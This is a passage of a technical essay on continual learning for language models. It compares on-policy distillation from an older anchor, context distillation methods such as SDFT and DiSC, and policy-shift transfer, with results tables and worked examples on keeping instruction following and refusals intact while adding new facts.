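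The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still behaved like a good chatbot. Its researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that already followed instructions well but had never seen the documents. They measured knowledge with questions about the documents and behavior with IFEval, a public test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase letters.

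### What the documents did to the assistant

Training on the documents alone raised the knowledge score from 18% to 43% and cut the IFEval score from 85% to 45%.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) show this kind of damage more clearly in *InstructReplay*. They taught three small chat models new facts from short question-and-answer pairs, and the median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Yet the models did about as well as before on a multiple-choice knowledge test that required no writing. The training had damaged how they responded more than what they knew, which is encouraging because an older version can supply the earlier way of responding.

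Thinking Machines first tried two standard remedies. One was to mix chat data into the documents. They took general prompts from a public collection called Tulu 3, had the original Qwen3-8B answer them, and trained on those answers along with the documents. With 70% documents and 30% chat, the model scored 36% on knowledge and 79% on IFEval. No mixture kept IFEval at 85%, not even chat data alone.

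That last result is odd, because the model was then training on its own answers. Thinking Machines saw the same decline when a larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained on its own samples. It suggests that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model a little. After that, the model is training on text that a slightly different model wrote.

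With the other remedy, a low-rank update using a LoRA adapter, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. There is also theoretical support for replaying old data rather than restraining the update. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang et al., 2026) analyzes a one-layer network and finds that regularization penalties change only how fast it forgets old facts, while replayed data changes where training ends up. However, the analysis covers only facts, not the manner in which a model responds.

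### How the old version scores each token

The researchers then took the model trained on the 70% mixture as the student and the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Each step of on-policy distillation went like this:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of Tulu 3 prompts, normally 64 prompts with four answers each.
2. The teacher computes the probability of every token in those answers, given the text before it. It writes nothing itself.
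3. Each token receives the score ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

Suppose the prompt asks for a letter written in lowercase. The student starts with "Please" with probability 0.8, but the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.02, so the score is ln(0.02/0.8), or about −3.7. If the student instead starts with "please", which it gives a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.9, the score is about +2.2. The average score over the student's own answers is the negative reverse KL divergence, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the two models agree.

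This is the penalized objective from the beginning, J(π), without the reward. Thinking Machines note that a program for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to implement this. Because there is no reward, the ideal optimum on every prompt in the batch is the old model itself.

The teacher scores each token without taking later tokens into account. In one example, a question asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens. Cohen and colleagues' silent agent benefited from the same pattern.

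Thinking Machines call the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher would probably have behaved the same way. This is true, but it is only reassuring where the developer still wants the teacher's behavior. On a question about last month's election, the outdated answer has the lowest divergence.

### The scores after distillation

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
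|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The final model is within two points of the best score in each column, so it nearly avoids the trade-off on these two measures. But distillation contributed less than the first and last rows suggest, because adding chat data had already raised IFEval from 45% to 79% before distillation added four points. Thinking Machines do not report distilling the documents-only model, which would have been a much harder test of the teacher.

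The rise in knowledge from 36% to 41% is more surprising, because the teacher had never seen the documents. The student probably knew these answers already and became better at giving them. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that a model can retain facts even when it fails to answer questions about them. They taught a model invented facts one after another, then examined the facts for which it later got every test question wrong. Learning each fact had raised the probability the model gave to a plain statement of it, and typically 69% of that increase remained. However, Thinking Machines give only one score per model, so some of the five-point rise may be noise.

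### Why the knowledge may have survived

The most likely explanation is that the researchers used the old model only on prompts unrelated to the documents. Suppose the student assigns a fact from the documents a probability of 0.9, and the teacher, which wasn't trained on them, assigns it 0.001. On a prompt asking for that fact, the correct answer would score −6.8, and continued training would push its probability back toward 0.001. This penalty doesn't arise on an unrelated prompt, such as a request for a lowercase letter, because the fact never comes up in the response.

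Shi and colleagues tested the choice of prompts directly. They taught their three models facts from technical documents and from biomedical articles published after the models' release, using a forward KL penalty toward the original model. They varied only the text on which they applied the penalty. The table gives averages over the three models and two subjects, in percentage points.

| Where the penalty applied | Rise in correct answers about new facts | Change in IFEval | Average decline on five general tests |
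|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The answers stating the new facts | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the old model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| The old model's replies to general instructions | 15.5 | about −3 | 2.4 |

Applying the penalty to general instructions protected behavior far better than applying it to the new facts, and the models learned just as much. This strongly supports Thinking Machines' choice of prompts.

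These results give weaker support to the idea that using the old model as teacher on the new documents would have erased the new knowledge, since the second row lost only about a point of learning. The loss was probably small because of the type of penalty. With the weight of 0.25 that Shi and colleagues used, a new answer to which the old model gives a probability of 0.001 can still reach about 0.80, because the ordinary training loss pushes it up and the forward KL penalty resists only weakly. Thinking Machines' distillation stage used the reverse KL with no opposing loss, so using the teacher on the documents in that stage should do much more harm, though they report no run that tested this.

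The two experiments also give somewhat different results on whether the student needs to write fresh answers. Shi and colleagues used replies that the old model had written once, before training, and their model lost only about three points on IFEval. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that training on answers saved from the initial model caused severe forgetting, while regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data largely avoided it. But these saved answers were for the new task, whereas those used by Shi and colleagues were responses to general instructions. The content of the saved answers therefore seems to matter at least as much as when the model wrote them.

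Even with unrelated prompts, the old model's influence can spread beyond the tasks those prompts cover. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on the Evon language models, describes a branch that improved at knowledge, code and reasoning when its developers trained it against a learned judge, but lost some useful habits. For example, when asked to extract a phrase from a passage, it wrapped the phrase in a sentence. The developers then distilled it from its own earlier version on about 30,000 mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. This recovered 81% of the losses, even though the prompts contained no extraction or translation.

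The teacher affected the newer gains in the same way. The prompts did not cover code either, and the student lost about a quarter of its gain there. It also lost two-thirds of its gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Its IFEval score, which had needed no repair, fell by 2.6 points. The developers conclude that distillation "moves everything".

Internal company documents are an easier case than public facts that change, such as who governs a country. Few chat prompts concern the documents, and the original Qwen3-8B had no firm answers about them to restore. After a change of government, the old model confidently gives the wrong answer, and a broad collection of chat prompts will probably touch on the subject occasionally.

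### Conversations about the new material

Neither of Thinking Machines' two tests covers conversations that require both the new knowledge and the old conduct. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to work out from internal records which colleague filed an anonymous complaint. The original model might have declined. The document-trained model has the facts to answer, and the distillation prompts contained nothing like this request. Distillation could protect the model's conduct here only indirectly, through the shared weights. Adding such conversations to the distillation prompts would protect it better, but because the original model doesn't know the new facts, doing so would also push the document-trained model toward answering without them.

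Instruction following is also a poor proxy for values. A model can get a perfect score on IFEval by following instructions such as writing in lowercase, and still help a stalker who asks for help.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They fine-tuned three models to write database queries and included 1,500 harmful examples in the training data, after which the models answered over 60% of harmful requests. They then trained each model with two teachers, the original model for harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model for database prompts. With the models' normal chat format used throughout, harmful answers fell to between 2% and 8%, close to the original models' rates, and query accuracy stayed within two points of its earlier level.

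This is better evidence than the IFEval score that a disposition can be preserved. The second teacher is also a sensible addition because it protects the new skill directly, whereas Thinking Machines had to hope the knowledge would survive. But this training can only restore refusals that the teacher already makes. When Guo and colleagues repaired and tested Llama-2 without the usual chat markers, it still answered 28% of harmful requests, compared with 19% for the original model in the same format. Writing database queries also rarely raises questions of values, so the experiment doesn't test the mixed conversations either.

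### A teacher from a different generation

Thinking Machines' teacher and student were the same network, one training stage apart. A real successor model may have a different architecture, have different initial training data and be far more capable than its teacher, and distillation behaves differently when the teacher and student have less in common.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, distilled models on mathematics problems alone and measured how much their predictions changed on other subjects. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from a copy of itself that had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its predictions changed about a ninth as much on other subjects as on mathematics. When it learned from Qwen3-8B, a model from another generation, its predictions changed 1.6 times as much on other subjects as on mathematics.

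The second student also got worse, falling from 26.1% to 24.2% on mathematics and from 49.8% to 47.1% on seven other tests, even though its teacher was better at both. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model from another generation differs from the student in many general habits, which the student picks up along with the mathematics.

Here the teacher was the newer model. An older teacher would usually also be weaker, which would cause further problems. A developer who distills an old model into a much newer one on chat prompts should expect changes far beyond chat, possibly to the new facts as well. Thinking Machines' result may depend on the teacher and student being more similar than an old anchor and a much newer model would be.

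### Repeating the process

Thinking Machines propose alternating the two phases indefinitely, so that a model learns new material, recovers its behavior from an earlier version, and then learns more. The recovery phase takes fairly little computing time. Qwen's developers reported that on-policy distillation produced a better mathematics score than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time.

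The old teacher cannot recover everything, though. If the second batch of documents erases what the model learned from the first, the original version never knew it and cannot restore it. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence and then asked about the first nineteen. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact it answered 46%. What mattered was how they taught the *later* facts. Switching those to varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 points, and changing how they taught the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. (A teacher that sees the new material in its prompt, as in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), is another way to write facts into a model.)

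Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tracked knowledge over ten generations of models. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and had a set share of them move between generations. Each generation of OPT-125m, a small model, trained on a mix of text written by the previous generation and fresh text stating where people currently lived. In "restart" lineages, every generation began from the original pretrained weights, while in "inherit" lineages, each continued from its predecessor's weights.

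The table shows results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10 and three runs. The first number in each cell is the share of people whose current city the model named, and the second is the share for whom it named a city they had left.

| People who move each generation | Restart | Inherit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% / 0% | 65% / 0% |
| 5% | 20% / 2% | 55% / 5% |
| 10% | 18% / 3% | 50% / 8% |
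| 20% | 15% / 5% | 40% / 14% |
| 40% | 12% / 8% | 28% / 21% |

The restart lineage, trained only on fresh text, named the right city for 52% to 55% of people at every rate of moving. When nobody moved, the inherit lineage did better because each generation added facts from new text to those it had inherited. The more often people moved, the more old addresses it retained. The restart lineage gave fewer outdated answers mainly because it had learned so little.

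Le describes the loss with a formula. Let q_t be the share of facts that generation t has right. Fresh text supplies a fact with probability φ. Otherwise the next generation can get it from its predecessor's text, which transmits it with probability σ, and the fact is still true with probability 1 − u:

q_{t+1} = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − u) · q_t

If φ is 0.3, σ is 0.9 and facts never change, the share of questions answered correctly settles at 81%. If a fifth of facts change each generation, it settles at about 60%, and Le's corresponding formula for outdated answers gives about 21%. Together these make 81%, so the model answers as many questions as before but gets about a quarter of those answers wrong. For people whom the text mentioned moderately often, the formula predicted the restart lineages' accuracy to within 2.3 points on average. It does not fit the inherit lineages, where new text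 overwrites old facts in the weights.

The original weights also helped when Le ran similar lineages on abstracts of research papers written after OPT's training data ended. The restart lineages levelled off in how well they predicted rare words, while the inherit lineages kept getting worse. In Le's account, restoring the original weights each time preserves general knowledge that copying cannot erode or make outdated, but those weights contain nothing about what has changed since. Inherited weights retain old facts whether or not they are still true.

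### Returning to one old model every time

A developer who went back to the same old weights at each generation would therefore have to reteach everything that had happened since. With limited fresh text, the penalty is roughly the gap between 19% and 65% in the table's first row. A real old model would also do worse than Le's restart lineages in one respect, because OPT had learned nothing about the invented people beforehand, while an old chatbot has firmly learned facts about real ones. If 5% of facts change per generation, about 40% of its answers will be out of date after ten generations.

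It is better to use the old model only to teach conduct, because the successor inherits its predecessor's weights and the knowledge in them. Le did not test such a teacher, and used tiny models with one type of fact and no dispositions to preserve. But the results suggest that the successor would also inherit outdated facts. Distillation from an old model will not remove them, so the developer would need enough new text to overwrite them.

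The developer could instead use the latest version as the teacher each time, which keeps the teacher's knowledge recent but lets losses in conduct accumulate. Thinking Machines' student scored 83% on IFEval, compared with 85% for its teacher. If each generation's score fell by the same proportion from its predecessor's, the tenth would score about 67%. A fixed teacher avoids this because the developer compares every generation with the same model.

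The fixed teacher works best on prompts whose right response does not change over time, such as the request for help with stalking. The developer would have to review these prompts at every generation, because a question that once tested only conduct can come to depend on a new fact, as the painkiller question did.

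## Giving the older model the new information first

A fixed teacher becomes less useful as more prompts depend on facts it was not trained on. A developer can keep using those prompts by putting the missing facts in the teacher's context (the text a model is given before it answers), then training the successor toward the informed answers. The successor gets only the question, so it has to store the new information in its weights. Researchers call this context distillation.

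This method suits mixed prompts such as the painkiller question. An older model given the regulators' warning can tell the pregnant user not to take the drug, and still ask what else she is taking and say when to see a doctor. The developer doesn't have to decide which words express facts and which express values, because the older model puts the new fact into its own answer.

### The worked example with an informed anchor

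Only one term in the formula for the ideal policy changes. If x is the question and c is the added text, then

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x, c) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose giving the anchor an article about the change of government raises its probability for the new name from 0.001 to 0.9 and leaves its probability of refusing the stalking request at 0.999. As before, the new name and compliance with the stalking request each earn one extra unit of reward.

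| Beta | New name, uninformed anchor | New name, informed anchor | Compliance with the stalking request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% | over 99.99% | 96% |
| Any, with equal rewards | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% |

At a beta of 0.2, the new name ends above 99% with the informed anchor, compared with about 13% with the uninformed one. The first row, with a beta of 1, matters more because the successor learns the new name and still refuses the stalker, which nearly avoids the trade-off for this one fact. No value of beta could do that with the uninformed anchor.

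The last row covers training that rewards only politeness, where the informed anchor holds the new name at 90% instead of erasing it.

### Learning from demonstrations

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues describe a method called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). The teacher and student begin as the same model. The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer to it, with an instruction to write a response of its own. The student receives only the question and writes an answer, and training reduces

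KL(π_student(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, c))

on the student's own text. This is the reverse KL divergence, though the researchers got better results in practice from the forward version, computed at each token.

They show that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, ln π(y | x, c) − ln π(y | x), which is positive for responses that the added text makes more likely. In the worked example, the reward is 6.8 for the new name and −2.3 for the old one. The article acts like a reward difference of 9.1, which is enough to overcome odds of 999 to 1 even at a beta of 1.

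To test new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the knowledge cutoff of their model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them. The teacher received both the article and the answer. Strict accuracy in the table requires every detail to be right. An example of an indirect question is which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

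| Method | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

The student did almost as well from memory as the original model did when given the article. That 91% also makes the 0.9 in the worked example a reasonable guess, although the model had no earlier beliefs about these disasters. When the teacher received only the article, strict accuracy fell to 75%, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. Most of SDFT's advantage therefore depended on having a correct answer to each question as well as the article.

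The researchers measured the loss of earlier abilities on three skills instead. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average score on six general tests.

| Method | Science questions | Using software tools | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then distillation from the original | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
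| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The third row is Thinking Machines' procedure, in which the teacher never receives the new material. Models trained with SDFT learned more and forgot less on all three tasks. When the researchers trained one model on the three skills in turn, it also lost little with SDFT, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill once training on the next began. SDFT took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning because the student has to generate its answers during training.

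TruthfulQA, one of the six general tests, comes close to measuring a disposition. It checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, which depends partly on knowledge and partly on honesty. The original model scored 47.9. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to between 36.8 and 39.8, and SDFT to between 46.5 and 47.3. The SDFT result is encouraging, but the six tests didn't include harmful requests or situations that encourage deception.

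### Learning from documents alone

A developer usually has news reports and no list of questions and answers. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, designed a method for that case, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC). It works like this:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one as the teacher and train the other as the student.
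2. Choose five sentences from a document.
3. For each one, give the teacher all the sentences before it. Give the student none of them.
4. Have both copies predict the chosen sentence token by token, and reduce KL(teacher ‖ student).

Suppose a report says that the assembly has elected Ana Ruiz, and the next sentence begins "The new head of government". The teacher has the earlier sentence in its context and predicts "Ruiz". The student doesn't, so it predicts the previous leader's name, and training corrects it. Where the earlier sentences don't affect the prediction, the two copies start out predicting the same thing, so training changes little. This probably explains why the method disturbs other behavior less than ordinary training, which pushes the model toward every word of the document. It also suggests that the student would learn very little about a fact that the report states once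 and never uses again.

The harder dataset has 5,000 invented news passages that contradict the models' existing knowledge. Each test question has four options, including outdated facts, and three of the four models initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In the table, the first number is the score on the new facts, and the second is the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

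| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5 / 80.7 | 20.1 / 85.3 | 26.4 / 72.7 | 16.3 / 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9 / 65.8 | 35.1 / 68.1 | 44.6 / 64.4 | 35.4 / 75.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1 / 69.8 | 33.7 / 64.9 | 37.4 / 70.0 | 30.8 / 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning, gentler settings | 36.3 / 76.7 | 33.9 / 82.0 | 38.5 / 69.7 | 32.6 / 83.7 |
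| DiSC | 44.2 / 77.7 | 44.9 / 79.1 | 42.3 / 70.0 | 37.4 / 83.2 |

The KL penalty in the third row pulls the model toward its original version, which lacks the new information, at a strength of 0.1. Comparing that row with the last is the closest thing to a direct test of giving the anchor the new information. The informed anchor did better on new facts for all four models, and at least as well on instruction following. The comparison favors DiSC, though, because Padmanabhan and colleagues tried ten learning rates for it and chose the one that scored best on the new facts while losing no more than about five points on instructions, mathematics or coding. They applied the same rule to ordinary fine-tuning in the fourth row. DiSC still scored 4 to 11 points higher on the new facts than that fairer baseline, with about the same losses on the other skills.

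Three of the four models learned more with DiSC than with fine-tuning without a penalty, so for those models DiSC meets the new-learning half of the test for escaping the trade-off. The scores are still low, since a model that answers 44% of four-option questions correctly has not learned the news very well. A developer would probably need more documents about each change.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to abilities that the models had acquired late, in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The more a skill had improved in that stage, the more of it fine-tuning removed, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. This suggests that refusals, which developers instill in the same stage, and honesty are also at risk, though the study measured neither.

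They also checked whether the KL divergence from the original model predicted forgetting. It did so moderately well for the invented news, but for a set of biomedical articles the correlation was negative in three of four cases. Each correlation used only six runs, so this is weak evidence, but it is another reason to test dispositions directly.

### A teacher that moves

DiSC's teacher is an anchor in the full sense, because its weights never change. SDFT's teacher is not. After every step, the researchers move its weights a small way toward the student's:

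teacher ← (1 − α) · teacher + α · student

They tried setting α to 1%, 2% and 5%. At 2%, the original weights make up only 13% of the teacher after 100 steps. A change in the student's values would therefore spread to the teacher, which would then stop correcting it.

Shenfeld and colleagues made this choice because two alternatives had problems. With a frozen teacher, training was stable but the student learned less, because the teacher did not benefit from what the student had learned. When the student served as its own teacher with no delay, training became unstable and diverged.

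*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a moving teacher can also cause a collapse. The paper tested a related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). In SDPO, the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution that the student wrote on another try. SDPO's inventors reported higher accuracy and a better balance between learning and forgetting than with GRPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to each question.

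Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four subjects in turn. The table gives the average score on ten tests after each stage.

| Last subject trained | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, teacher moving 5% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

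The collapse came when the required answer format changed. Mathematics and science prompts require a formatting command that puts the final answer in a box, while tool-use prompts do not. The collapsed model repeated that command endlessly. Wang and colleagues explain this as a loop in which the student writes the command, the teacher has absorbed enough of the student to assign it a high probability, and the next update makes the student more likely to write it again. The method trains on every token, so it reinforces a frequent token many times in a single answer.

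Other runs support this account. When coding replaced tool use as the third subject, the model kept most of its coding and science scores, although its tool-use score still fell below 1%. Leaving three-quarters of the tokens out of the loss raised the average after the third stage from almost zero to 23.5.

A frozen teacher prevented the total collapse shown in the table but didn't stop the forgetting. On a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average with a frozen teacher fell from 51.6 to 11.6 over three stages. GRPO improved both models' averages, and its listed settings for Qwen3-4B-Thinking include no KL penalty. In these experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning without an anchor preserved earlier skills better than distillation from an anchor that had been given the new information.

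In that comparison, the learning rate for SDPO was ten times that for GRPO, so some of the forgetting may come from larger steps. A run at equal rates would show how much. The experiment also didn't test SDFT or DiSC. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports no collapse with a moving teacher over three skills, but those runs used a different model and a different loss. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes SDFT, where the teacher receives a reference answer, from SDPO, where it receives feedback from the environment.

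There is also a theoretical reason to expect informed teachers to move a model further than necessary. Among all policies with a given success rate, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original keeps the original's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence of a student that matches the teacher exceeds this minimum by exactly the student's KL divergence from that closest policy.

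For example, suppose the original model answers correctly 10% of the time, using ten wordings equally often. Raising accuracy to 90% with the ten wordings still equally likely requires a divergence of 1.8 nats from the original model. A teacher that has read one of the wordings might put the whole 90% on it, which requires 3.8 nats for the same accuracy. The extra divergence changes only how the answer is worded, which is part of what an anchor is supposed to protect.

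One compromise is to freeze the teacher for several steps, replace it with the current student, and freeze it again. On mathematics alone, Wang and colleagues averaged 72.9 on five tests this way, compared with 71.9 for a permanently frozen teacher and 65.3 for one that moved 5% each step. But each replacement discards the older model, as happened in NVIDIA's long training runs.

### Skills the older model cannot use

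Putting a name in the context is enough to make an old model use it. A skill is harder, because the old model has to follow the demonstration well enough to continue it. The anchor gave each token of the 40-token solution a probability of 0.1. If a worked demonstration raises this to 0.9, the penalty for adopting the solution falls from 92 nats to about 4, and at a beta of 0.2 the successor produces it 69% of the time. If the anchor follows the demonstration poorly and gives each token only 0.3, the penalty is still 48 nats and the successor never learns the solution.

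The results for different model sizes fit this. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SDFT did worse on science questions than ordinary fine-tuning, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to the small model's weak ability to learn from its context. SDFT beat fine-tuning by four points with the 7-billion model and by seven with the 14-billion model. The researchers also found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning first, even with demonstrations. An anchor and its successor one generation later could easily differ in this way.

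None of these experiments used an anchor from an earlier generation. Such an anchor would probably fall further behind on skills, though it might still handle names and dates well.

### Choosing the documents

Someone has to decide what the older model reads for each prompt, and the search for relevant documents will sometimes fail. Suppose the successor sees the question about the government many times, but the anchor has the article only half the time. With the reverse KL divergence and no reward, the successor learns the average of the anchor's log-odds with and without the article, which gives the new name a probability of just 9%. With the forward KL, it learns the average of the probabilities, about 45%. If the article is missing only 5% of the time, the figures are 85% and 86%. Occasional failures are therefore tolerable, but the successor's answers will stay outdated on facts the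 search often misses, especially under the reverse KL.

False documents are a worse problem, because they influence an informed anchor as much as true ones do. Suppose there was no change of government, but a hoax article leads the anchor to give the false name with probability 0.9. At a beta of 1, the successor gives the true name only 23% of the time, even though the reward favors it by one unit. The strong penalty that makes the informed anchor attractive also makes it harder for the reward to correct a mistake in the documents.

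The documents can change how the older model behaves as well as what it believes. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that earlier researchers used context distillation to build a written set of principles or a persona into a model, so the method does transfer behavior, and it could do so unintentionally. In a small example of this with SDFT, the student sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had no text, because the teacher had used them. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

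A change in refusals would be harder to notice. In the earlier experiments with PACT, the anchor stopped favoring a refusal once its context contained the start of a harmful answer. Police reports or court records about stalking might have a similar but weaker effect. If such material raised the anchor's compliance with the stalking request from 0.1% to 1%, the successor's compliance at a beta of 0.2 would rise from 13% to 60%. A developer can check for this before training by placing the same documents in front of requests the older model normally refuses and counting how often it still refuses.

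## Transferring the change that training made instead of the older model's behaviour

The methods so far train the new model to match the older one on at least some prompts, so it can pick up the older model's weaknesses along with its values. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) showed that matching a weaker model can lower a stronger model's performance, and how to avoid this. The student, R1-Distill-7B, solved 56.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the teacher, a smaller model called JustRL-1.5B, solved 51.3%. Training the student to match the teacher lowered its score to roughly 50%, while training it on what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher raised its score to 63.1%.

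Before its own reinforcement learning, the teacher had solved only 28.5% of the problems. Feng and colleagues compare its probabilities before and after that training and call the difference its policy shift:

Δ(y) = ln π_after(y) − ln π_before(y)

The shift is positive for responses that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Anything the teacher did equally often before and after training cancels out in the subtraction, including mistakes that training didn't change.

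A developer who wants to keep an older model's values could use the same method with different checkpoints, saved before and after the training that gave it those values. Both checkpoints lack the same recent facts, so the change between them should also exclude the outdated answers.

### Recovering a reward from two checkpoints

The formula for the ideal policy explains why a shift can serve as a reward. Suppose training brought the teacher to the best policy for a reward r, with a penalty of strength β toward its own starting point. Then

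π_after(y) = π_before(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing both sides by π_before(y) and taking logarithms gives

Δ(y) = r(y)/β − ln Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. The difference between their shifts is the difference between their rewards, divided by β.

In the earlier example, training at a beta of 0.2 raised the new head of government's name from 0.1% to 13%. That is a shift of about +4.86 for the new name and −0.14 for the old one. The two differ by 5.0, which is one unit of reward divided by 0.2. Anyone who has both checkpoints can therefore work out which responses the reward favored without ever seeing the reward. They can't work out its size, because a reward difference of 5 at a beta of 1 would leave the same shift. (Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, a common way to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers,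 relies on the same identity.)

Real training often breaks the assumption behind this derivation. Feng and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their own reinforcement-learning runs, which leaves no beta to divide by. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of shift in *Waypoint-OPD* but do not assume that a finite training run reaches the optimum.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any tuned model is optimal for some reward, given by the log-ratio of its probabilities to those of the model it came from. This makes the formula true by definition, but it also means the recovered reward includes everything training changed, even unintended side effects. If training the older model on values also made it flatter its users, transferring the change would teach the newer model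 to flatter them too.

### The student's objective

The method, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), trains the student to maximize

J(π) = E[Δ(y)] − α · KL(π ‖ π_S)

Here π_S is the student as it was before this stage, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The same algebra as before gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π_S(y) · (π_after(y)/π_before(y))^(1/α) / Z

Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher. Direct-OPD instead trains it to match a reweighted version of its own starting distribution, in which the probability of each response is scaled by the factor by which training changed that probability in the teacher.

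Suppose the older model complied with the stalking request half the time before its values training and 0.1% of the time afterward. The values training had nothing to do with the change of government. The new model already knows the new name but complies with the stalking request half the time. With α at 1, the two methods give these results:

| | Older model, before and after values training | New model at the start | Trained to match the older model | Trained on the shift |
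|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the stalking request | 50%, then 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gives the new name | 0.1%, then 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% | 99% |

In this idealized case, transferring the shift avoids the trade-off without anyone having to sort prompts or find documents. It works only if values training didn't change the older model's factual answers. Suppose that training included conversations about medicines in pregnancy, and raised the probability of the model's outdated reassurance about the painkiller from 70% to 99.9%. A new model that gives the correct warning 99% of the time would give it only 19% of the time after training on that shift.

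Feng and colleagues have the student write answers of up to 2,048 tokens. At each position, both teacher checkpoints score the student's 16 most likely next tokens. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive shifts and lowers the probability of those with negative shifts. Each token's update depends only on its own shift, not on those of later tokens. The scale of the shift is unknown, and no single α suits every pair of models, so the researchers adjust α between 0.5 and 2.5 during training. They raise it by 1% when the average shift on the student's likely tokens is positive and lower it by 1% when the average is negative.

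### Results on mathematics and code

The table gives scores on AIME 2024, then AIME 2025, for two teachers. JustRL-1.5B's training had raised its own scores from 28.5 to 51.3 on AIME 2024 and from 24.0 to 37.5 on AIME 2025. QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger model from a different training process, had gone from 61.8 to 72.5 and from 49.5 to 62.3.

| Student | Source of the shift | Before | After |
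|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | JustRL | 48.3 / 36.8 | 58.3 / 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | JustRL | 72.5 / 65.6 | 77.6 / 68.8 |
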